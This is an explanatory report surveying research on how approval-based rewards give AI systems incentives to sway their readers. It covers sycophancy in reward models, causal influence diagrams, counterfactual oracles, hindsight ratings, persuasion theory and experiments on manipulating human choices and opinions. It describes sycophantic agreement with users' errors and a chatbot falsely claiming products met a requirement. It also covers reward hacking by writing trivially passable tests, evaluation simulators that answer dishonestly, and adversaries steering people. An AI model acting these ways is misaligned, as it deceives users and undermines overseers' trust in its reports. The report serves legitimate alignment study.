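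More data corrects the mistakes a reward model makes in imitating its evaluators, but not the evaluators' own mistakes. In the worked example, the reward is the reader's actual confidence rather than an imitation of it, and accuracy still falls to 47%. A reward model trained on a billion of her ratings would only reproduce her trust in the well-argued falsehood more accurately.

### How often do reward models favour agreement?

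To find out whether real reward models would amplify sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took quiz questions from a standard test in which the user expresses a doubtful view. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The correct answer is no. In other questions, the model has already answered, and the user says the answer doesn't seem right and asks if the model is sure.

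A language model wrote 128 answers to each question, 64 under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Three publicly available reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. All three had learned from people's comparisons of answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

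The second theorem implies that weak optimisation should increase sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduce it on the rest. The researchers checked this with best-of-N, using answers from a different model that had received no special instructions. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on the first group of questions and less often on the second. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

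These results support the theory's prediction about direction. They also count against the claim that rewarding approval always makes a chatbot less honest, because the reward models scored the correction higher on most of the questions. But if a chatbot becomes more honest on six questions and more sycophantic on four, a user who can't tell which kind she has asked won't know whether to trust the answer.

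Optimisation can only amplify a preference already in the reward, and the reward models learned their preferences from people. Shapira and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the reward model favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one is positive. Because this is an average of log-odds, a few comparisons in which annotators strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement. Annotators might therefore choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction.

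One possible reason annotators prefer agreement with someone else's mistake is that they share it. If so, the preference should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because her question already reflects her beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy than training on independent annotators' ratings, though they didn't test this.

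### When approval selects truth

The first theorem also shows that rewarding approval improves accuracy exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among true answers than among false ones. Under weak pressure, readers only need to approve of true answers more on average, but under very strong pressure, the answer they approve of most must be true. Readers who are right most of the time easily meet the first requirement but may still fail the second.

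One way to meet both is to let evaluators see the outcome before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe an ordinary rating as a forecast. At the end of a conversation, the user estimates how well things will turn out, using beliefs the conversation has just shaped. The system can therefore raise its rating by making her too optimistic, but her optimism no longer helps it if she rates after seeing the outcome.

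Waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate them. The simulation may be wrong, but its input doesn't include the conversation, so the system gains nothing by trying to distort the simulation. They trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the simulated outcome. A language model gave the ratings in both cases. People who tried the chatbots gave them almost the same immediate rating, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. The average value of what they chose was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second, on a scale where −1 is a product that fails the buyer's requirement and 1 is the cheapest that meets it.

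In principle, an evaluator who knew the system well enough could judge it without seeing outcomes. Lang and colleagues show that if she knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its consequences, the gap between how good its work looks and how good it is disappears. A woman who knew how often the chatbot says "eye strain" to people with something worse would give the phrase no more weight than it deserved. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it gets harder to approach as training keeps changing the policy.

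Answers can also help a reader form accurate beliefs by showing how confident the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that users tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models when they read the models' default explanations. Adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence made users better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if reward is the reader's confidence, as in the worked example, training works against this remedy, because an honest "I'm not sure" lowers her confidence and therefore the reward.

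### Tone, length and flattery

Approval depends on more than belief, contrary to the argument so far, because people also give high ratings to answers that are polite, thorough or flattering. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an annotator may favour an answer because it feels supportive, even if she doesn't share the user's view. Lang and colleagues mention a model by Kausik and colleagues in which the evaluator's choices depend on a hidden state, like a mood, that changes over time. If the search covers moods as well as beliefs, "a search over beliefs" seems the wrong description.

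Some of these influences work by changing the evaluator's beliefs. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. An evaluator who rewards length may therefore be rewarding the confidence it gave her. Praise for a business plan may also persuade its author that the plan will succeed. But a sympathetic opening line may cheer up the woman with the headache without changing her opinion of its cause.

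The formula can take this into account if s(x, y) stands for the reader's whole state of mind after reading, with her beliefs as one part of it:

r(x, y) = A(s(x, y))

The reweighting formula and the three theorems still hold, because they don't depend on where the reward comes from. But the conclusion has to be broader: training selects answers by the states of mind they produce. It selects them by beliefs only to the extent that ratings would differ between two answers that left the reader in the same mood but with different beliefs.

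The condition for selecting truth also becomes harder to meet, because being able to check is no longer enough. The reader who can check gives the well-argued falsehood 0.30. If it also flatters her and she adds 0.60 for that, the falsehood's reward is 0.90 again. At β = 10, accuracy then falls from 97% back to 47%, although she doesn't believe the answer any more than before.

Rewarding pleasantness doesn't reduce accuracy if true and false answers can be equally pleasant. If every answer gets an extra 0.60 for its friendly tone, every weight grows by the same factor, Z grows by that factor too, and the probabilities don't change. A chatbot can be courteous whether or not it is right, but it can agree with a mistaken user only by giving a false answer.

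This makes it hard to say how much of the preference that Shapira and colleagues measured was for agreement itself. They acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may also have made the answers sound more encouraging or assertive, and they didn't control for the answers' length or how strongly they expressed emotion. Some of the reward models' preference on those 30% to 40% of questions may have been for tone.

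## Which rewards give a system a reason to influence its reader?

Approval depends on the reader's beliefs or mood, but other rewards might not. A developer could instead reward an oracle for correct predictions, for good outcomes, or for answers that nobody reads. To choose among these, the developer needs to know which would give the oracle a reason to change the reader's beliefs. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have developed a method for working this out that requires only a diagram of what affects what.

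### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows connect three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent its reward, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the arrow leads into a decision node, the system has the value of the first node when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none of them leaves a utility node.

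One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and receives a reward for clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want it to change the user's opinions so that clicks become easier to get. The part of the diagram that matters here is

posts → user's opinions → clicks

together with a direct arrow from posts to clicks, since a user may click on a post simply because it looks interesting.

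A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting reward. The definition compares two quantities. One is the reward the system expects from its best decision. The other is the reward it would expect from the same decision if X, and only X, took the value it would have had after some other decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*,

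E[U_{X_d} | what the system knows] ≠ E[U | what the system knows]

Here U is the total reward, E is the expected value under π*, and X_d is the value X would have had after d.

In an invented example, political posts stir up a user and get eight clicks, while apolitical posts would get six, so a system rewarded for clicks does best to show political posts. If the user saw the political posts but held the opinions that apolitical posts would have left, they would click only five times. Because five differs from eight, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. It gets three of its eight clicks by changing those opinions, and without them it would have done better to show apolitical posts. If the user would click eight times with either set of opinions, any change the posts made to those opinions would be only a side effect.

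Nobody knows such numbers before building a system, but Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone can show where an incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the system decides, and replacing it with X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the reward, changing X can't alter the reward. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive. They also proved that whenever the full path exists, some numbers produce the incentive. "Admits" leaves open whether the real numbers do.

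### When the reward is accuracy

An accurate oracle sounds as if it should have no interest in its readers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, tested this with an earlier version of the method. Their oracle gets a reward if its answer turns out to be correct, and people read the answer before the outcome is known. The diagram contains the path

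answer → state of the world → reward

because people act on what they read. If the oracle predicts next week's price of a stock, its readers will trade on the prediction and may make it wrong. They may also make it right. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and withdraw their money, and the company may fail for that reason. The prediction is then *self-fulfilling*.

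A prediction affects the world only through what its readers believe and what they do as a result. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore have an incentive to influence people's beliefs even if nobody rates its answers. Suppose that a prediction that a company will go bankrupt would come true 95% of the time, because investors would flee, and a prediction that it will survive would come true 80% of the time. The reward then favours predicting bankruptcy, although most such companies would survive if the oracle predicted survival.

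A simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke lets readers calculate the size of this effect. It has 26 invented companies whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. If people see a forecast, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The table applies this rule to the company that would have made 6 without a forecast.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Squared error if people read it | Squared error if nobody reads it |
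|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 0.36 | 36 |

If people read an oracle's forecasts and the oracle is rewarded for accuracy, it does best by forecasting a profit of 10.5. That forecast is exactly right, but the forecast itself creates 4.5 of the profit. Forecasting 6, the company's profit without any forecast, earns the oracle a lower reward.

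For many questions, an oracle's answer can't change the fact that makes it correct. Nothing the oracle writes can change 17 × 23 or the date of the next eclipse. The cause of a headache that has already started is also fixed, although whether the woman will feel better tomorrow may depend on what she reads today. When the fact is fixed, the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the fact, and a reward for accuracy gives the oracle no incentive to influence anyone.

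### When the reward is approval

Neither of these papers draws a diagram for an oracle whose reward is a reader's rating, but the same rules apply to it:

answer → reader's belief → rating

In the diagram, the answer is the decision, the rating is the utility, and the reader's belief lies on the path between them. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on that belief. A second arrow, directly from the answer to the rating, can represent the effect of a pleasant tone, but adding it doesn't remove the path through belief.

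We can test the definition on the earlier example with four types of answer. The reader who can't check facts gives her highest rating, 0.90, to the well-argued falsehood. She would have rated it 0.60 if she had held the belief that a plain truth produces. Because the two ratings differ, the system has an incentive to influence her belief. It also has this incentive with the reader who can check facts. She gives her highest rating, 0.85, to the well-argued truth, and she too would have given 0.60 with the belief that a plain truth produces. An incentive to influence belief is therefore not always an incentive to deceive.

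Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the same theorem in *MONA* and reached a similar conclusion about approval. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, trains a system to maximise only the reward for its next step, which removes the incentive to prepare a trick in one step and benefit from it in another. An overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future, so that the system still acts sensibly over longer periods. In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that a trivial program could pass, but their method did not.

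Farquhar and colleagues point out that the system still has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well. They list sycophancy as a problem their method can't fix. Writing one answer and receiving one rating is a single step, so making an oracle short-sighted doesn't protect the person who rates it.

### Rewarding only unread answers

Another approach is to cut the arrow between the answer and its reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* does this as follows.

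1. A person asks a question whose correct answer will become known, such as what profit a company will make next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw determines whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually, someone will. In that case the oracle gets a reward of 0 whatever it wrote, and it shuts down before the person reads the answer.
4. Occasionally, nobody will, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*. A program waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer, and gives the oracle a reward for accuracy.

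In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues made a separate diagram for each result of the draw. The diagram for when people read the answer has no arrow into the reward, and the one for when nobody reads it has no arrow from the answer to the world, so neither contains a complete path from answer to world to reward.

The reward in the erased case is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula with the highest expected value when the oracle reports what it really expects. Squared error with a minus sign is one example. If F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer, then

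E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

If o has no effect on F, the oracle can change only the last term, which is best when o = E[F]. Since the reward is zero unless an erasure happens, the oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be given that nobody reads the answer, and an unread answer can't affect F.

The best forecast for the company in the table is therefore 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on all 26 companies, and its error on unread forecasts fell to zero. Its error on the forecasts people did read stayed above zero, because a company then made 7.8 after people read its forecast of 6.

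That error is one drawback of the design, since an investor who wants to know what will happen after everyone has seen the forecast gets an answer about a different world. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking about things that don't depend on whether people know the answer. For a question with several possible answers, it may be enough that publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

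The design also works only if someone can later measure whether the answer was right. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people would have to give the treatment in the erased cases and record what happened. This rules out many of the questions for which developers use approval because they have no better measure.

Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 10,000 questions give it 100 training examples, and each one leaves somebody without an answer. That person can't simply ask a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then describe a world in which people read the second one's reply. This would bring back the influence the design was meant to remove.

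### Leaving beliefs out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let people see everything the system produces but calculate its reward as if this output hadn't changed them. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through anything delicate.

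To calculate it, the designers choose a default action and estimate what the delicate variable would have been after it. They then score the system's real action with the variable held at that estimate. If the default in the example with invented clicks is apolitical posts, political posts score five instead of eight, because the calculation uses the opinions that apolitical posts would have left. Apolitical posts still score six, so they become the better choice.

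Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with a simulated agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long route is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

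Farquhar and colleagues also tried path-specific objectives on a simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The method slowed the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But interests kept changing, and they changed somewhat even when the site chose articles at random. Removing the incentive protects people only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and say is hard to prove.

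The designers must also estimate what a person would have believed if the system had acted differently. Experiments can't generally reveal this beyond a single step without further assumptions, and even a person's actual beliefs are hard to observe. Which beliefs count as delicate is an ethical choice that the mathematics doesn't determine.

Removing the path through opinions or beliefs is a bigger problem for an oracle than for a recommender, which still gets clicks from posts that suit the user's existing interests. If a developer removes the path through belief from the approval diagram, only the arrow for tone is left. Suppose the developer scores the woman's rating as if the answer hadn't changed any of her beliefs about her headache. A correct explanation then gets no reward for informing her, while a kind opening sentence gets its full reward. The developer could instead ignore a narrower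 set of changes, such as those to her opinion of the chatbot's competence, and let her beliefs about the headache count. But then the system keeps its incentive to influence the beliefs on which she will act.

### Rating after the consequences

The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate, keeps beliefs in the reward but changes how they get there. When a chatbot advises a shopper, its answer can affect her rating by two routes:

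answer → belief → purchase → outcome → rating

answer → belief → rating

The chatbot can influence an immediate rating only through the shorter route, because the rating reflects the benefit the shopper expects before she knows the outcome, which Liang and colleagues call the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* is based on the simulated outcome instead, so her beliefs affect it only through what they lead her to do. The chatbot still has an incentive to influence her beliefs, but it gains by leading her to a product that turns out to suit her.

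They recruited 200 participants online for their user study of the two shopping chatbots. Each participant saw a list of products with some features hidden and had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants asked about features and prices, received pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. The participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

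The chatbots' ratings were nearly equal until the participants learned the outcome. The average for the one trained on immediate feedback then fell to 2.65 out of 5, while the average for the one trained with hindsight stayed at about 3.7. The rate of regret, measured by whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Immediate ratings of the first had no significant correlation with the value of what people chose, so a company monitoring those ratings would have learned almost nothing about whether it was helping its customers.

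In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three available had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Some of the hindsight-trained chatbot's honesty carried over to other subjects. On a test of hallucination, meaning invented facts, the original model scored 0.44 on average. After training only on shopping conversations, the version with immediate feedback scored 0.43 and the version with hindsight scored 0.50.

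Hindsight helps only as far as the outcome is informative. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have lost any approval for it. If the woman with the headache rests and feels better the next day, she may credit the advice even if she would have recovered anyway. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages. Because evaluators consider the conversation as well as the outcome, the incentive to win approval through the conversation itself may weaken without disappearing.

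Basing approval on real outcomes can reward a system for multi-step strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues forbid it in the MONA paper. Their experiments showed that such strategies can return when approval depends on outcomes. Using real outcomes makes it harder for a system to earn reward by persuading the rater, but it again lets the system earn reward by influencing the world, which was the problem with stock forecasts.

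### Why a reward model leaves the path intact

Everitt and colleagues suggest a different fix for the system that recommends posts. Its designers could train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, because the model's predictions wouldn't change.

A reward model seems to do the same for an oracle. During policy optimisation nobody has to read the answers, and the diagram is just

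answer → predicted rating

With no person on the path, the theorem finds no incentive to influence anyone.

But Everitt and colleagues' repair requires the model to predict whether the *original* user would click on a post, ignoring any effect earlier posts have had on the user's opinions. They suggest training the model on the clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually.

An ordinary reward model can't meet the equivalent condition. It learns from ratings that people gave after reading the answers, so it predicts A(b(x, y)), the approval of a reader the answer has already influenced. If its predictions are accurate, optimising against it produces the same policy as optimising against the raters.

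Showing answers one at a time, as Everitt and colleagues suggest for posts, wouldn't keep an answer from influencing its own rating. A user can see a post before other posts have changed her opinions, but she has to read an answer to rate it, and the answer persuades her as she reads. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to establish the facts before reading the answer. For a medical question, a doctor could examine the patient, write down a diagnosis, and only then compare the chatbot's answer with it.

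Each time developers retrain the reward model on new ratings, the policy's answers can again affect its reward through real people, because those answers have influenced the raters. Experiments are needed to determine whether the errors that policies learn to exploit come from the reward model itself or from the people it imitates.

### Matching beliefs instead of changing them

Even an evaluator who can't be influenced may reward false answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes about facts its evaluator can't observe. The evaluator makes a best guess from what she can observe, and an answer earns 1 if it matches her guess and 0 if it doesn't. As long as she doesn't observe the answer, it can't affect the reward through her guess, so the system has no incentive to change her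 mind.

Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* if it earns the greatest possible reward under any change in its circumstances. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, then every robustly capable system answers dishonestly. Such a system, which they call an *evaluation simulator*, gives the answer that the evaluator would believe, even when its own best guess is different.

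Error-free ratings during training don't remove the risk. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A system that predicts whether code is correct and a system that predicts the engineer's labels give the same answers throughout training. Their answers differ later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. If the training procedure doesn't favor one of two equally capable systems over the other, it may produce either.

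Cutting the path through the reader's mind therefore removes the reward for changing her beliefs but leaves the reward for agreeing with them. Everitt and colleagues call the second kind of incentive a *response incentive*. A variable has one if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, make a different decision if the variable changed. When a user writes "I think the answer is Yes" and the highest-reward reply depends on that remark, the system has a response incentive on her opinion. Sycophancy can arise this way without the system changing anyone's beliefs.

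### Who chooses the nodes?

A critic may say that the approval diagram assumes its conclusion, because the incentives it shows depend on which nodes the modeller includes. If the diagram were only answer → rating, it would show no incentive to influence the reader's belief, because it would have no node for belief. Adding a node for her retina would produce an incentive to influence her retina. Other causal models have the same problem. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and warn that a bad model can lead to mistakes about safety.

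Omitting a node is usually less serious than omitting an arrow. If a modeller leaves belief out of the diagram, it can still show that the answer affects the rating, but with less detail about how. But a modeller who forgot that people act on stock forecasts would leave out the arrow from answer to world and wrongly conclude that the oracle had no incentive to influence the market.

To test whether an arrow from belief to rating belongs in a diagram, researchers can keep the answer the same, change the reader's belief by other means, and see whether her rating changes. Liang and colleagues came close to doing this. Their participants rated the same conversation twice, and buyers learned between the ratings whether the product met the requirement. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell by more than a point. Some of the fall may reflect disappointment at a bad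 purchase, but that disappointment came from what the buyers had just learned.

The critic is right that the retina is also a means to the rating, as is every other step between the answer and the button. Belief has no special status in the theorem, but it matters more to people than the other steps because they act on their beliefs and have an interest in their being true.

### From an incentive to behaviour

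The theorem also leaves open whether a system will act on an incentive. An evaluator who gave every answer four stars would fit the approval diagram, but the system would learn nothing from her ratings. The definition describes optimal policies, which real training only approximates. Everitt and colleagues add that their diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. The covariance formula for weak and strong optimisation can make this comparison for approval, but it requires actual ratings.

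Krueger and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if that behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Krueger and colleagues tested the difference with a simple prediction task. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training produced learners that predicted zero and ignored this opportunity. The researchers then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Many of the resulting learners exploited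 the opportunity, although the task and the measure of performance were the same. Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed a similar test even when the learner was restricted to present rewards, so that restriction wasn't a reliable safeguard.

In the prediction task, the incentive stayed hidden because the benefit came one step too late for ordinary training to count it. Approval comes without that delay, since the woman reads the answer, forms a belief and presses the button, and training credits the press to that same answer.

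Slower kinds of influence may stay hidden for longer. A chatbot that gradually made its users less critical would get better ratings next month, but training on single answers wouldn't reward today's answers for that. A company that compared several versions over many months and kept the one with the happiest users would be selecting for this influence, much as Krueger and colleagues did when they copied their best learners. They tried to prevent this by moving learners between environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

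## How far can answers move what people believe?

An incentive to change readers' beliefs matters little if answers can hardly change them. Economists have worked out how far a sender can influence a perfectly rational reader, while psychologists and AI researchers have measured how far programs can influence ordinary people.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a *sender* who chooses what information a *receiver* gets. The receiver knows how the sender produces the information and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given evidence.

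In their example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts, and the receiver is a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the judge's estimate of that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the result honestly.

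If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and gives it for an innocent one three times in seven. Of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get the result "guilty". The judge knows this, so after that result she puts the chance of guilt at 30 in 60, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

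Her beliefs are still right on average. In 60% of cases she ends up believing that the chance of guilt is 0.5, and in 40% she is certain of innocence:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a rational receiver's later beliefs must average to the belief she started with. This is the only restriction, so for any spread of beliefs with that average, some investigation can produce it.

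The prosecutor has therefore steered the judge's verdicts without misleading her. When she thinks the chance of guilt is 50%, half of those defendants are guilty. But his investigation has not made her verdicts more accurate. She would have been right about 70 defendants in 100 by acquitting everyone, and she is still right about 70, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits.

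The rule about averages also limits how often a sender can make a receiver confident. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted (0.3/0.9). Similarly, suppose the woman with the headache knows the chatbot's policy and knows that 80% of headaches like hers are harmless. Whatever the policy is, it can make her 95% sure that her headache is harmless in at most 84% of cases (0.80/0.95). Whenever she is 95% sure, she has a 95% chance of being right.

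Kamenica and Gentzkow's results also show that, if every reader were like this, what approval rewards would depend on the shape of the curve relating the sender's reward to the receiver's belief. The sender does best by revealing everything if the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, and by revealing nothing if it is concave.

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the woman's rating is her confidence in the one she now thinks more likely. Her rating is lowest when she is undecided and rises as she becomes more certain of either diagnosis. This makes the rating a convex function of her belief, so an oracle that knows the diagnosis gets the highest average rating by always telling her. Suppose instead that she rewards good news, and that a fall in her hopes lowers her rating more than an equal rise lifts it. The rating is then a concave function of her belief, and the oracle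 gets the highest average rating by telling her nothing useful. If she is rational, rewarding the oracle for her approval can leave her uninformed, but it can't make her beliefs wrong on average.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, when the receiver is rational, the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication, including those in which he can say anything he likes. A sender who could lie would therefore do no better than this honest prosecutor, because a receiver who knows that the sender may lie discounts what he says.

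### Where the guarantee fails

In a later survey, Kamenica (2019) describes the receivers in this theory as people who understand how information is generated and react to it rationally. A reader who does not meet both conditions can end up systematically wrong.

Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the investigation never makes a mistake, so each "guilty" result convinces her completely. Under the same investigation as before, her average belief in guilt is 0.6, twice the true rate, because she is wrongly certain that the 30 innocent people she convicts are guilty. The prosecutor can now do even better with a test that gives the result "guilty" for everyone.

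Chatbot users are in a similar position, because few of them know how often a model's confident answers are wrong. In the earlier example with four types of answer, half of the starting model's well-argued answers were true, compared with three-quarters of its plain ones. A reader who knew these rates but couldn't tell which answers were true would give well-argued answers a confidence of 0.50 and plain answers 0.75. The reader in the example who couldn't check answers mistakenly trusted the well-argued ones more.

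Imperfect reasoning has a similar effect even when the reader knows the source. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) returns to the prosecutor, but with a judge who follows a rule named after the economist David Grether:

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes's rule. If α is less than 1, the judge gives too little weight to what she already knew, a common error that psychologists call base-rate neglect. Her belief then moves towards 50–50 every time she hears something, even if what she hears is uninformative.

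With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the prosecutor can get 76% of defendants convicted with one report, compared with 60% from a rational judge. If he first sends an empty report, the judge's belief rises from 30% to about 40% even though the report contains no information, and he can then get 87% convicted. The paper proves that a second step always helps the prosecutor when α is between 0 and 1, and never helps when it is 1 or more.

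### Training a program against people

Whether a program can learn to exploit such weaknesses is a question for experiments. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested it in three simple games. They used the same procedure each time:

1. They recorded how people played the game under ordinary conditions.
2. They trained a neural network, the *learner model*, to predict a person's next move from the earlier ones.
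3. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the *adversary*, to push the learner model's moves in a chosen direction.
4. They let the adversary play against new people.

Training the adversary directly on people would have taken too long, so the learner model stood in for them, much as a reward model stands in for evaluators.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. It earned its own reward by getting people to choose one particular square, the target. Because people saw only the result of the square they had chosen, the adversary could use up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to pick it. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two equally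 rewarded squares.

The second game tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary could decide only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about the player. Even with these limits, it raised the average number of mistakes slightly, from 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random to 11.7.

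The third game, which involved trust, had ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were sending more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary whose reward was highest when both sides earned the same, and it narrowed the gap in earnings.

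In the first game, the adversary's tactics were suited to people in particular. When the researchers set the adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, it got the target chosen only 55% of the time. An adversary trained against Q-learning got the target chosen 73% of the time against that algorithm, but 58% against the learner model of people. Like the robot's gait on a slippery floor, each policy suited the environment in which it had developed.

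The adversary scored 76% against the learner model and 70% against real people, so most of what it had learned from the model also worked on the people the model imitated. This counts against the idea that a policy optimised against a model of people exploits only the model. However, Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such a model can predict people badly in situations absent from its training data, and a stronger search would reach more of those situations.

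These games measured choices, not beliefs, and none of them used language. They show that a trained program can steer people's choices through a very narrow channel, but they don't show what it could do with sentences.

### Changing political opinions

The largest studies of how far language models can change people's beliefs come from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

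The average shift was 9.4 points. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading 200 words it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%, which are smaller gains than one might expect from conversation. These figures imply that one short text, the closest thing in the study to an oracle's answer, moved opinions by about seven points. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained.

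Giving models the participant's existing opinion and reasons, and in some cases her age, party and other details, added only 0.4 points on average to their persuasive effect. Supplying a large quantity of facts helped more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. The readers' minds affected the result mainly through a susceptibility that most of them shared.

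### Choosing replies by the beliefs they produce

One part of the same study closely resembles the search over beliefs that this report's formulas describe. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. They then used best-of-N selection with this prediction as the reward. At each turn, a language model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted change.

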